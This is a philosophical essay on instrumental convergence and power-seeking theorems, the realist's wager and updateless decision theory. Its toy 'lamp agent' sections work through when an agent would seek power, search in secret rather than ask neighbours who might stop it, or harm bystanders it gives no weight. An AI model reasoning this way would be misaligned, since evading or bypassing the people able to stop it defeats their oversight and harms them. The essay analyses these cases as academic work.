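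He finds a second bias, towards acts that leave more choices for later, and this one can be strong. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If the prizes are equally likely to be her favourite and she cares about nothing else, she takes the first prize one time in ten and otherwise waits.

An agent that wants more choices may still risk its survival to get them, though. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that leaves her no further choices, or play Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she lives. All else equal, she is much more likely to play, because many more of her possible plans begin with playing.

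Sia's last bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. She changes them only if she ranks getting the first prize with new desires above getting either prize with her present ones. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

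None of this conflicts with the search example, because the lamp agent's desires aren't random in Gallow's sense. The lamp agent values any two worlds with equally many lamps the same, while Sia might value for its own sake the world in which she immediately presses a button.

One objection is that comparing complete plans in pairs measures the wrong thing. Suppose an agent wants a wardrobe either as far left or as far right as possible, and we think the two desires equally likely. Its four plans are to push the wardrobe one metre left or right by hand, or to fetch a trolley and move it ten metres left or right. In any pair of plans, one leaves the wardrobe further left than the other, so the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Yet it is certain to fetch the trolley, whichever desire it has.

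So complete plans can have equal odds even when there is full agreement about the first step. The example does break Gallow's third condition, because if we learn that the agent likes the wardrobe one metre to the right, we can infer that it would like ten metres even more. Gallow includes the condition to avoid building in assumptions about what Sia wants. But treating similar worlds as unrelated is also an assumption, and a rather odd one, since an agent with such desires would hardly ever want anything as simple as more lamps.

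Arbital suggests sampling from goals that can be written as short computer programs, and calling a strategy convergent if an agent would have reason to follow it under at least 90 per cent of them. This fits the wardrobe better, but the threshold is arbitrary and the article relies on intuition to judge whether a strategy meets it. The disagreement is largely about which goals to count, and that seems hard to settle without knowing where the agent's goals come from.

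### More options, but which options?

In a 2025 paper on power, Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes, without assuming that desires for different outcomes are unrelated. An agent with a trolley can still move the wardrobe one metre, so fetching the trolley adds options without removing any.

Tarsney proves that an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that strictly adds to its options, if we know only that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes and have no reason to expect it to favour any particular one. Suppose each of the four places for the wardrobe is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Half the time, the favourite requires the trolley. If the agent tosses a coin the rest of the time to decide whether to fetch the trolley, it fetches it three times out of four overall.

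Survival, information and resources can all be forms of power in this sense. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the outcome its death would have led to, so surviving adds options. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it, so it loses no options. Money and energy may improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. If a position improves an agent's options for every goal it might have, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will take at least a small risk to reach it.

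But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two positions:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
- In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 0.25, and the others have a chance of 1/12 each.

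An agent that is easy to please might give one outcome a utility of 0 and all the others 1. It prefers the first position, worth 1, to the second, worth about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and all the others 0. It prefers the second position, worth about 0.25, to the first, worth about 0.11.

Agents that can hardly affect what they value may be hard or easy to please. The lamp agent is hard to please, because it will almost certainly end up with no lamps, and it wants a better chance of the rare good outcome. A farmer who worries only about a meteorite hitting her barn is easy to please, because almost every outcome suits her. She would rather have insurance or a stronger roof than a bigger lottery prize. If we know only that an agent has little influence, we can't tell whether it would seek a better chance of a rare good outcome or protection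 against a rare bad one.

The prediction is stronger if an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position has a higher expected utility than absolute power, and Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents that maximise expected utility should therefore find such power tempting, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The theory predicts much less in a world with many competing agents, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power means giving up a quiet life.

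### Agents whose chances are poor

Whether such an agent would seek information and resources depends partly on which option has poor prospects, staying where it is or trying to gain power.

Suppose gaining power would let the lamp agent light 1,000 lamps for certain, and failure would leave it with none. If it would otherwise expect to light one lamp, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 0.001. An agent that would otherwise expect to light 900 lamps should try only if its chance is above 0.9. This fits Tarsney's remark that agents with very limited influence may accept large sacrifices or risks for absolute power.

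But now suppose that failure also costs the agent something it values as much as ten lamps. An agent with one expected lamp should try if its chance of success s satisfies

1,000s − 10(1 − s) > 1

which makes the threshold about 0.011, eleven times what it was. For the agent with 900 expected lamps, the threshold hardly changes, rising from 0.9 to about 0.901. An agent with almost no influence will therefore take a long shot if it has nothing to lose, but a small cost can be enough to put it off. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent with unknown goals is to seek power when it would probably fail and would pay heavily for failing. The answer depends on what we assume about its goals and the costs.

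### Does being active make it dangerous?

An active agent may still be harmless. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the case for catastrophe requires much more than the claim that power is useful. Agents would also have to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

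Thorstad examines two attempts to prove that artificial agents would seek power. In a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent adds up the utility it gets from different regions of the universe and can move resources between them. If a region's state can change the agent's utility by at most c, the agent will take resources from that region whenever the best plan for doing so gains it more than c elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to how he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little about them. He says the model gives no reason to expect designers to make an agent care so little about the region where people live. If they gave that region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it.

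The other model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, counts the ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach. Switching off leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so under most assignments the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. One could object that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then we could no longer predict what it will do by counting states. If one instead accepts the result, people could keep agents out of trouble by giving them a Dreamland.

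These are good objections to treating the theorems as evidence of catastrophe, but they don't show that agents would be safe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers the reply that developers may fail to give AI systems the right goals. He accepts that they will sometimes fail, but says only an extreme failure would make an agent care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighs their losses. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and its answer was no. This suggests it understood what was wrong with the plan, but a model's answer is weak evidence of how an agent would act.

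The lamp agent fails in this way because it gives no weight to its neighbours. In the regional model, c is zero for the place where they live, so any gain in lamps is enough reason to harm them. If it gave them some weight, its poor chances would help to protect them. Searching gains it only 8.5 lamps over pressing at once, so it wouldn't search if it counted the harm as worse than losing 8.5 lamps. An agent that could raise its chance from 0.1 to 0.99 at the same risk would gain 840.5 lamps, so it would have to give the harm roughly a hundred times as much weight before it chose not to search.

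Its neighbours may also have no objection to the search. Tarsney points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way. That might happen to the lamp agent if it needed electricity its neighbours were using, or if they might stop it.

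Suppose the 5 per cent risk comes entirely from neighbours who might catch the agent searching, and it could remove that risk by asking their permission. If they agree, searching is worth 10 lamps. If they refuse, the agent can still press its button for one lamp. Searching in secret is worth 9.5 lamps, so the agent should ask only if the chance of agreement is above about 94 per cent. If that chance is 80 per cent, asking is worth 8.2 lamps, and the agent should search in secret unless it values respecting the neighbours' wishes at more than 1.3 lamps. With a prize of a million lamps instead of a thousand, it would have to value respecting their wishes at more than 1,300 lamps.

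## May the agent ignore worlds in which nothing matters?

The lamp agent can ignore the closed world because the same number of lamps burn there whatever it does. Some philosophers would ignore a much larger group, all the worlds in which nothing matters.

*Nihilism* is the view that nothing has value in itself and that nobody has a reason to do, want or feel anything. *Non-naturalist normative realism* (*realism* for short) is the view that there are facts about what matters and what we ought to do, and that these facts don't depend on anyone's opinion and can't be reduced to facts about the natural world.

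Suppose someone gives realism a probability of only 1 per cent but is sure that nothing matters if it is false. She thinks that if nothing matters, it makes no difference what she does, so she acts as if realism were true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "the realist's wager". It is an extreme case of acting for the sake of an improbable world, because she gives the other 99 per cent no weight.

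### The danger of believing that nothing matters

One argument for betting against nihilism is about what believing it would do to us. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, retells a story about the philosopher R. M. Hare, whose Swiss guest read Camus and despaired because he thought nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that calling something important just expresses concern about it, and that he was in fact concerned about many things. Kahane thinks the despair was confused for another reason. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter that nothing matters. Nihilism, if true, would give us no reason either to despair or to carry on as before.

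Kahane is more worried about people believing nihilism when it is false. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who comes to believe that nothing matters will stop believing that particular things matter, just as someone who learns that a room is empty stops believing that the doctor is in it.
2. What people care about mostly follows what they think is valuable. If you decide that bird-watching is worthless, you will probably stop caring about it.
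3. So someone who came to believe nihilism would probably stop caring about many of the things they now value.
4. If some of those things do matter, this would be a disaster, because the person would no longer respond to them.
5. If nothing matters, nobody loses anything by wrongly believing that some things do, and nobody gains anything by being right.

Kahane concludes that we have a reason to avoid believing nihilism, even if the evidence for it is extremely strong. He thinks we even have a reason not to investigate whether it is true.

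He is unsure what a convinced nihilist's life would be like. Hunger and pain might still move her, or she might do even less. He mentions patients with brain damage who can speak and move but hardly ever do either. One who recovered explained that her mind had been empty and that "nothing mattered". These patients are probably as close as real people come to the inactive agent. Unlike the agent, they have plenty of influence over things that people ordinarily value, but they have stopped caring.

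One objection to Kahane's prediction is that philosophers who deny that there are values seem to live normally. Kahane replies that most of them deny only moral values, and that people can assert a view without believing it. He adds that anyone who stopped acting because of nihilism would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. The first two replies are fair, but together the three make his prediction rather hard to test.

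Step 4 also has a problem. Some things may matter, but we may be badly wrong about which. If suffering were good and scratching your ear were a great evil, it might be best if we all stopped acting on our values. O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, compares this to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because we have so much to gain if he exists. The objection is that a different god might punish people for believing in the Christian one.

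Kahane answers that his argument needs only a weak assumption, that if anything matters, our values are somewhat more likely to be roughly right than badly wrong. Suppose nihilism has a probability of 0.97, the chance that our values are roughly right is 0.02, and the chance that they are backwards is 0.01. If losing our concerns would do 100 units of harm in the second case and 100 units of good in the third, then keeping them is ahead by

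0.02 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 1

The 0.97 doesn't appear in the sum, but the result would change if more were at stake in the backwards worlds. O'Neill also doubts that we are entitled to even this weak assumption. Kahane can reply that any practical argument is useless to someone who thinks suffering is as likely to be good as bad.

### Parfit's Wager

Derek Parfit has a shorter argument, which doesn't depend on psychology. It concerns *irreducibly normative truths*, which are truths about what we ought to do or believe that nobody could restate in purely descriptive terms. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

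- **First premise.** It might be true that we ought to believe that there are irreducibly normative truths.
- **Second premise.** It couldn't be true that we ought not to believe this, because if there are no such truths, there is nothing we ought or ought not to believe.
- **First conclusion.** We therefore have reasons, or apparent reasons, to believe that there are such truths, and no reasons against.
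- **Second conclusion.** So this is what we ought rationally to believe, though without claiming to be certain.

In *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?*, Beardsley (2022) calls this argument "Parfit's Wager" and defends each step. The first premise requires only that we can't rule out irreducibly normative truths. Ockham's Razor, the principle that we should prefer theories that postulate fewer things, may make such truths improbable but can't show that they are impossible.

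An opponent could reject the second premise by saying that anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to follow the evidence, including evidence against realism. Beardsley replies that such reasons, like Hitler's reason to invade Britain, only describe how to satisfy a desire and don't justify anything.

Beardsley thinks that comparing the possible outcomes is enough to establish the first conclusion, which requires only apparent reasons. The second conclusion requires an actual reason, so Beardsley adds a principle called *Normative Superdominance*. One option superdominates the others if it meets three conditions:

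- Its best outcome is better than any of theirs.
- Its worst outcome is at least as good as their best.
- Its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of each of the others.

According to the principle, we have at least some reason to choose such an option. Beardsley applies it to these three:

| | There are irreducibly normative truths | There are none |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that there are | We believe what we ought to | Neutral |
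| Believe that there aren't | We believe what we ought not to | Neutral |
| Suspend belief | We fail to believe what we ought to | Neutral |

Believing superdominates, so by the principle we have a reason to believe. But Beardsley argues that any genuine reason involves an irreducibly normative truth. If we have even one such reason, then such truths exist. The argument starts from the mere possibility of these truths and concludes that some exist.

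Beardsley accepts that the argument is circular in one way, because we need to follow rules of inference to reach a conclusion that implies we have a reason to follow them. Beardsley thinks this is no worse than using Ockham's Razor to explain why Ockham's Razor works.

A more serious problem is that nobody who takes nihilism seriously should be confident in the added principle, Normative Superdominance. If nihilism is true, there are no reasons, so any principle that supplies one is false. Someone who accepts the table and is 99 per cent sure of nihilism should therefore be at least 99 per cent sure that the principle is false. She can't use it to become less sure of nihilism unless she has independent grounds for accepting it.

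O'Neill also doubts the table, because there could be irreducibly normative truths even if it weren't true that we ought to believe in them. In her example, the best life is spent turning as much of the world as possible purple while never believing that there are any normative truths. Perhaps nobody should take this possibility seriously, but it is enough to stop belief from superdominating.

### Believing and acting are separate bets

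A reason to believe something usually comes from evidence, but Kahane's comes from the effects of having the belief. Both differ from a reason to act as if the belief were true. For example, the lamp agent has a reason to press its button but no reason to believe that the button works.

People who wager on realism sometimes confuse acting as if it were true with believing it. A friend of Carlsmith's wondered whether to become less confident in evolution, because realists find it hard to explain how evolution could have given us accurate moral beliefs. This would be a mistake, and the wager doesn't require it, since someone can act as if realism were true while still expecting it to be false.

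O'Neill describes a bet that involves action rather than belief. Someone who suspends judgment about whether there are any reasons, and about what they would be, can either try to comply with any reasons that apply to her or not try. If there are none, neither option has any value, but if there are some, she is more likely to comply with them if she tries. O'Neill predicts that a person who thinks about this will become motivated to try, but doesn't claim that the person has a reason to.

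But suppose a demon has arranged things so that the world goes better if she doesn't try. O'Neill replies that nobody could decide not to try for that reason, because the decision would be an attempt to comply with it. Over a longer period, a person who learned about the demon could still comply by taking a drug that stopped her from deliberating.

Another of O'Neill's examples is closer to the football fan's situation. The only valuable thing in the world is a replica of the Eiffel Tower in Australia, and someone stuck on a remote Atlantic island cannot help build it. O'Neill holds that this person has no reason to do anything, and she groups this world with worlds that contain no reasons at all.

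But suppose the islander likes swimming and would have to give it up to spend her days working out what reasons she might have. If there are no reasons, she has missed out on swimming she would have enjoyed. O'Neill's bet has no downside only if this loss doesn't count, and it isn't obvious that it doesn't.

### Martha's deals

Carlsmith makes losing the realist's wager much worse. Martha, an angel who knows the truth about metaethics, offers you a deal. She will give you $100 if realism is true, but will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false.

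Suppose you are 99 per cent sure of nihilism and give realism the remaining 1 per cent. The realist's wager then leads to this calculation:

| | Realism (0.01) | Nihilism (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | You get $100 | More than a hundred people burn |
| How much it matters | As much as $100 | Not at all |
| Contribution to the expected total | As much as $1 | None |

By this reasoning, you should take the deal even though you are almost certain that everyone will burn. Carlsmith thinks the deal is plainly terrible and that any reasoning that favours taking it contains a mistake. He suggests two places where the mistake might be.

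First, the table leaves out the possibility that realism is false but things still matter. Perhaps pain is bad and friendship is good in a purely natural world, without any further facts to make them so. Let n be your credence in this view, and let H be the number of times worse the burnings would be than losing a dollar. You should take the deal only if

0.01 × 100 > n × H

which means that n must be below 1/H. If H is a billion, you have to be more than 99.9999999 per cent sure that this view is false. Carlsmith points out that metaethics is a confusing subject and a strange place to be so certain.

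He also offers a test in which nobody gets hurt. A red button saves one life if realism is true, and a blue button saves N lives if it is false. Suppose you give realism 10 per cent, nihilism 89 per cent, and the view that things matter without realism 1 per cent. If you count only lives that matter, the red button saves 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 lives in expectation and the blue one saves 0.01 × N. They tie when N is 10. If N is 9, by this count you should press the red button, which means choosing a 10 per cent chance of saving one person over a 90 per cent chance of saving nine.

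Carlsmith would press the blue button even if it only gave one person a 50 per cent chance of survival when realism was false. He suggests that people who like the wager work out the N their credences imply and ask whether they'd be indifferent at that number.

A realist might answer that everything matters more if realism is true. If a life matters ten times as much, the buttons don't tie until N is 100, and at 99 you should still choose a 10 per cent chance of saving one person over a 90 per cent chance of saving 99. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the idea that objective value is special. But if the two theories agree about everything else, it seems natural to count a life the same under both. And if extra importance can decide the matter, perhaps we should bet on a God whose commands matter more than secular moral facts, or on an invented monster whose commands supposedly matter unimaginably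 more still, which would be Pascal's mugging again.

Carlsmith's second explanation is that you may care about what happens even if nihilism is true. He tests this with another deal, in which Martha gives you $100 if nihilism is false and burns everyone if it is true. This seems like a bad deal even though the burnings happen only in worlds where nothing matters, which makes the deal worth 0.9 × $100 = $90 if nihilism has a probability of 10 per cent.

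Carlsmith argues that nihilism doesn't require indifference. If there are no facts about what we ought to care about, then it isn't a fact that we ought not to care about the children. People who think nothing objectively matters generally still love their families and avoid fires.

He imagines a judge asking a representative of each world whether you should take the deal. The realist says yes, and the nihilist can't say no, because her world has no facts about what anyone should do. But if the judge asked what the representatives wanted, she would object desperately. Similarly, suppose one tribe protects its temples because a god floats above them, a second because the temples are the god, and a third because it loves them, although it no longer believes in the god. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to one temple in each of the first two tribes' lands and burn all thousand of the third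 tribe's temples. This deal looks good only if the tribes agree that only protecting the god counts.

The realist's best answer is that a decision is an attempt to work out what one *should* do, so wants that nothing justifies should not influence it. Carlsmith doubts that all decisions are like this. Someone who sees a deer caught in barbed wire may untangle it because she wants it to go free, without asking whether she should. She seems to have made a decision, or at least something very like one.

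What Carlsmith calls *indifference-ism* would make the burnings easier to ignore. On this view, there are facts about what we ought to care about, and we ought to be indifferent to everything. Bostrom's infinite worlds, in which nobody can change the total value, come close to this for some utilitarians. Carlsmith hesitates to let people burn in those worlds too, but he would rather accept that deal than either of the others.

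The calculation also assigns a value of zero to worlds in which nothing matters. O'Neill discusses an objection by the philosopher Jeffrey that outcomes in these worlds have no value, which is different from having a value of zero. O'Neill replies that one option can still dominate another, since neither is better in a world where both lack a value. That works when realism and nihilism are the only possibilities. But if you give some credence to things mattering without realism, neither accepting nor refusing Martha's deal dominates. You then have to compare their expected values, which are undefined if any possible outcome lacks a value.

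### What can the wagerer say?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay who is sympathetic to the wager can't see how to determine what matters unless realism is true, but doesn't claim that things matter more if it is. On this view, acting as if realism were true is the only way to have a basis for deciding what to do.

This is a more appealing reason for the wager, but it doesn't justify ignoring the other worlds. If you don't know what matters in a world, your guesses about it cancel out only if they balance exactly. You would have to think burning the children was as likely to be good as bad. The commenter could say that without realism there is nothing to guess about, but then the question is again whether wanting the children to live is enough to make their survival matter.

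The same commenter distrusts Martha's deals. They would refuse even a bet that paid them $100 if 2 + 2 = 4 and burned a hundred children if it didn't. The warning is good, because our horror at such an offer may be little evidence of how we weigh possible worlds. But it doesn't affect the two-button test, where both buttons save lives.

Other critics argue that things can matter even if realism is false. One comment compares importance to taste. Food can be tasty to someone without being tasty independently of how it tastes to anyone, and a person's friends can likewise matter to her without mattering independently of everyone's attitudes. On this view, failing to protect them in a world where realism is false can be as great a loss to her as any other. The wager then begs the question, because she has no reason to ignore such worlds unless she already accepts that only objective importance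 counts.

Realists reply that people can be wrong about what matters even when they know exactly what they want, which is hard to explain if mattering is only a kind of wanting. Kahane points out that if "matters" means "matters objectively", and nothing matters objectively, then our caring about things can't make it true that something matters.

But even if the realist is right about the word, the wager also needs the premise that you should give no weight to what you merely care about. Some people may feel this way. Carlsmith imagines a wagerer who says, "I only care about people-that-matter." For her, the worlds without realism do cancel out, and she has no reason of her own to refuse Martha's deal. Most people aren't like her, and the wager gives them no reason to change.

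Some critics think the realist's idea of a reason is so confused that claims about such reasons can't be true or false. If so, it is unclear how anyone could guess what those reasons would favour. A realist can answer that many careful philosophers claim to understand the idea, and that a modest critic should allow that they might. This seems right, but it only shows that realism has some probability, not that all the other worlds should count for nothing.

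### Is it wrong to make your commitments depend on metaethics?

*Immoral realism* (Hayward, 2019) objects to realism on moral grounds. We judge people partly by what would make them abandon their commitments. You may reasonably reconsider what you owe your partner if you learn they have been cheating on you for five years. But if you would stop caring about them because they gained weight, something is wrong with your commitment even if they never do.

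Hayward compares three conditionals. A baseball fan might say that if the Mets lose tonight, nothing matters. Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov* thinks that everything is permitted if there is no God. Parfit thought that nothing would matter if there were only natural facts. Hayward finds all three objectionable if anyone means them seriously.

Hayward's argument against the third relies on the fact that non-natural truths have no causal effects. So your partner's pain, your promises and your years together could all be just as they seem even if there were no such truths. Hayward thinks you would betray your partner if you stopped caring about them for that reason.

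A realist could reply that the fact that she ought to comfort her partner is itself a non-natural fact, so she isn't making his importance depend on something separate. Saying that she wouldn't have to comfort him without that fact is then a harmless tautology. She could also reply that an unpleasant belief may still be true, and that she is confident that the non-natural facts exist, so she has no plans to leave him.

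These replies seem fairly strong as a defense of a realist who believes in realism, but they help the wagerer less. She thinks realism is probably false, so by her own estimate her partner probably lives in one of the worlds she ignores. She will let him suffer in those worlds if doing so brings a small gain in the realist ones.

### How constant does a world have to be?

In practice, the wager often makes no difference. For instance, Carlsmith thinks preventing suffering looks good on most views about the nature of value. He also allows that the wager is better than total despair for someone who really would be indifferent to everything without it.

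It can still matter when someone's other beliefs depend on whether realism is true. For example, she might think that creating more happy people is good if realism is true but not if it is false. Carlsmith also mentions that the wager once led the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to want the singularity (roughly, the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people) as soon as possible. Yudkowsky later came to think this was a serious mistake.

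For cases in which the views conflict, we can ask how little someone would have to care about worlds without realism before taking Martha's first deal. Let k be the weight she gives to people's lives there, where 1 is the weight she gives them if realism is true and 0 is no weight at all. The deal is worth taking if

0.01 × 100 > 0.99 × k × H

If H is a billion, taking the deal is justified only if k is below about one in a billion. Someone who cared about those worlds only a millionth as much would still have to refuse, because that k is far too large. If Martha threatened more people, k would have to be smaller still, and only a k of exactly 0 would justify taking the deal however many she threatened.

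So an agent can safely ignore a world, whatever is at stake there, only if its acts make no difference to that world's value to it. Accepting Martha's deal changes a lot in the worlds without realism, and the realist can't assume that these changes don't matter to the agent, because that is what Carlsmith denies.

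## When does a policy made for an improbable world do harm in the others?

The lamp agent can ignore the closed world only because its button does nothing there. Most real actions that are unlikely to succeed have side effects. For example, a woman who digs up her garden to look for buried treasure will certainly ruin the lawn, even though she probably won't find any treasure.

Suppose some lamps are already burning in the closed world, and pressing the button there puts out two of them. In the open world, pressing still lights 1,000. Compared with waiting, pressing now changes the expected number of lamps by

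0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 2 = 1 − 1.998 = −0.998

so the agent should wait. If it went on planning as though the open world were the real one, it would count on 1,000 lamps and press. That was a harmless shortcut while the button did nothing in the closed world, but now it leaves out a cost. An agent that still uses it makes a mistake by its own values.

### How much harm is worth risking?

Let p be the probability of the open world, G the gain from pressing there, and L the loss from pressing in the closed world. Pressing is better than waiting when

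p × G > (1 − p) × L

so the agent breaks even when L is pG/(1 − p). For the lamp agent, this is 1/0.999, or about 1.001 lamps. It should press if that would put out one lamp in the closed world, but not if it would put out two.

If pressing puts out one lamp, the agent gains only 0.001 lamps on average, and 999 times out of 1,000 it leaves the planet darker. So a sensible agent can do harm in nearly every world for the sake of an improbable one. This is no more a mistake than insuring a house that never burns down. The premiums leave the owner poorer in nearly every world, but she pays them because a fire would ruin her.

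The same comparison works with more than two worlds, so an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do its own values more harm than good, even when it will almost certainly do some harm.

For the same prize, the agent can justify risking less as the open world becomes less likely. At a probability of one in a million, a prize of 1,000 lamps justifies risking only about a thousandth of a lamp. A prize of a million lamps would justify risking a whole lamp, so an agent with unbounded utility might accept large and nearly certain losses if the prize were big enough. Bounded utility limits these losses. If an agent's best and worst outcomes are 1,000 units of utility apart, it will never risk more than about a thousandth of a unit for a world with a probability of one in a million.

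### When the harm falls on someone else

Now suppose that pressing the button in the closed world puts out no lamps but floods the cellars of forty neighbours. The agent gives no weight to cellars, so pressing is again worth one expected lamp, and it presses. Pressing is the right choice by the agent's values, but those values conflict with the neighbours', whose cellars flood 999 times out of 1,000.

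The break-even loss of 1.001 lamps doesn't protect them, because it applies only to losses that the agent counts. Flooding forty thousand cellars wouldn't change its decision. If it regarded each flooded cellar as being as bad as losing c lamps, it would wait whenever

0.999 × 40 × c > 1

which means that c would have to be above about 0.025. A very slight concern for the neighbours would be enough, but the agent has none.

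The harm can also add up across agents. Suppose a town has a thousand agents, each of which values something different and has its own button with a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of working. If they all press their buttons, the residents can expect about 999 floods, and on average one agent gets what it wants.

People who want to prevent the harm need to know which kind it is. If the agent is putting out its own lamps by mistake, they can show it the calculation. If it is flooding cellars, its calculation is already correct, so they would have to change its values, restrain it or offer it something in exchange.

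### Telling the worlds apart

An agent that can find out which world it is in before it acts can avoid most of the damage. Suppose the lamp agent has a test that is right 99 per cent of the time in either world, and that pressing again puts out two lamps in the closed world. The table shows how each policy changes the expected number of lamps.

| Policy | In the open world | In the closed world | Overall |
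|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always press | +1,000 | −2 | −0.998 |
| Press only if the test says "open" | +990 | −0.02 | about +0.97 |

The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.97 lamps for the test, which was useless to it when pressing had no downside.

Even when the test result is "open", the agent is probably in the closed world. Out of 100,000 cases, about 100 are open and 99 of those give the result "open", but so do about 999 of the 99,900 closed ones. The probability that the world is open is then 99/1,098, or about 9 per cent. Following the test is still worthwhile, because there are 1,000 lamps to gain if the world is open and only two to lose if it is closed. It would be worthwhile even if the test were right only slightly more than two thirds of the time.

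The agent can sometimes use a button as its own test. Suppose it has two buttons, which light 1,000 lamps each in the open world and put out two each in the closed one, and it can see what happens when it presses the first. If lamps come on, it presses the second as well. If two go out, it stops. This plan is worth

0.001 × 2,000 − 0.999 × 2 = 0.002

so trying one button is worthwhile if there are two, even though it would be a mistake if there were only one.

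An agent that doesn't mind flooding cellars would ignore the test, even though it is free and could spare the neighbours 99 floods out of every 100. The agent gains one expected lamp if it always presses, but only 0.99 if it presses only when the result is "open", because the test misses one open world in a hundred.

In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the pseudonymous writer AlephNeil gives a general account of when one world's policy affects another. AlephNeil draws a decision problem as a tree whose branches are the ways things might go. A box surrounds all the points where the player sees the same data, and she has to follow the same strategy at each of them. If she never forgets anything, and nothing in the tree depends on her strategy except through her own moves, she can work out what to do by reasoning backwards from the end. If her utility is also the sum of what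 she earns at each move, she can solve each box without considering the others.

So with a perfect test, the lamp agent could press in the open world and wait in the closed one, and neither choice would do harm in the other world. A conflict between worlds can arise only if the agent can't tell them apart or one of AlephNeil's two conditions fails.

Forgetting can cause a conflict within a single world. A driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at either whether he has already passed one. In the version in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, he gets 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he never leaves, he gets 1. But if he drives on with probability q at each exit, he can expect

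4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

which is highest when q is 2/3, at about 1.33. Acting at random helps him because he wants to do different things at two places that look the same. It wouldn't help the lamp agent with a single button and no test. Pressing half the time would just lose it half as many lamps as always pressing.

### A conflict that knowledge doesn't remove

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* is a thought experiment about Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices perfectly. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. After the coin lands tails, Omega tells you all this and asks for the money.

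| | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin is tossed, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but anyone who is actually asked to pay loses $100 and gains nothing. Testing which world you are in wouldn't help, because you already know the coin landed tails. The conflict arises because Omega bases what you get on heads on its prediction of what you would do on tails.

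The coin needn't be fair. If it landed heads only 2 per cent of the time, the policy's expected value before the toss would still be 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102, although 98 per cent of the people who adopted it would lose money.

The usual procedure is to *update*, which means dropping the worlds your evidence rules out and choosing the best act in those that remain. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, so you refuse. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed, you instead choose the policy with the highest expected utility by the probabilities you had before you observed anything. An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, but it also counts what its policy would achieve in worlds it now knows aren't real, so it pays.

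People who would pay can point out that everyone agrees on the policy before the toss. At that point, even an agent that updates would sign a contract forcing it to pay, if Omega offered one. Someone building an agent whose winnings they would keep would also build one that pays. A way of making decisions seems defective if the people who use it would pay to be bound by a different one.

AlephNeil argues that the mugging is equivalent to a much easier problem, in which you must answer yes or no without knowing how the coin landed. "Yes" wins $10,000 on heads and costs $100 on tails, and "no" does nothing. You should obviously say yes. According to AlephNeil, a perfect prediction of your choice can be treated as another instance of you making it, so the two problems call for the same answer. This makes the mugging the lamp agent's problem again, with one choice that applies in two worlds.

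But the argument relies on AlephNeil's contentious assumptions that there is no difference in principle between you and an automaton that functions in the same way, and that all the outcomes of a random event occur, in parallel universes. Someone who thinks that the coin landed tails and that nothing else happened can reply that nobody anywhere received $10,000. Her reply is weaker if Omega makes its predictions by running a detailed copy of her that also believes the coin landed tails. She then can't be sure she isn't the copy, so she may have a reason to pay even if she updates.

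The advance agreement isn't decisive either, because a disposition can be useful even when acting on it is foolish. A shopkeeper known to chase thieves however dangerous it is will probably lose less stock than her rivals, but it still isn't sensible for her to run into traffic after a boy who stole an apple.

It is also unclear how far back an updateless agent should go when it judges a policy. If you had known from the start that the coin would land tails, the policy of paying would have been worth −$100. A machine could use the probabilities that its designers gave it, but a person has no obvious starting point. The starting probabilities could also be badly wrong. If the designers gave a high probability to a world that never existed, the machine might keep making sacrifices for that world whenever it believed that world contained a predictor.

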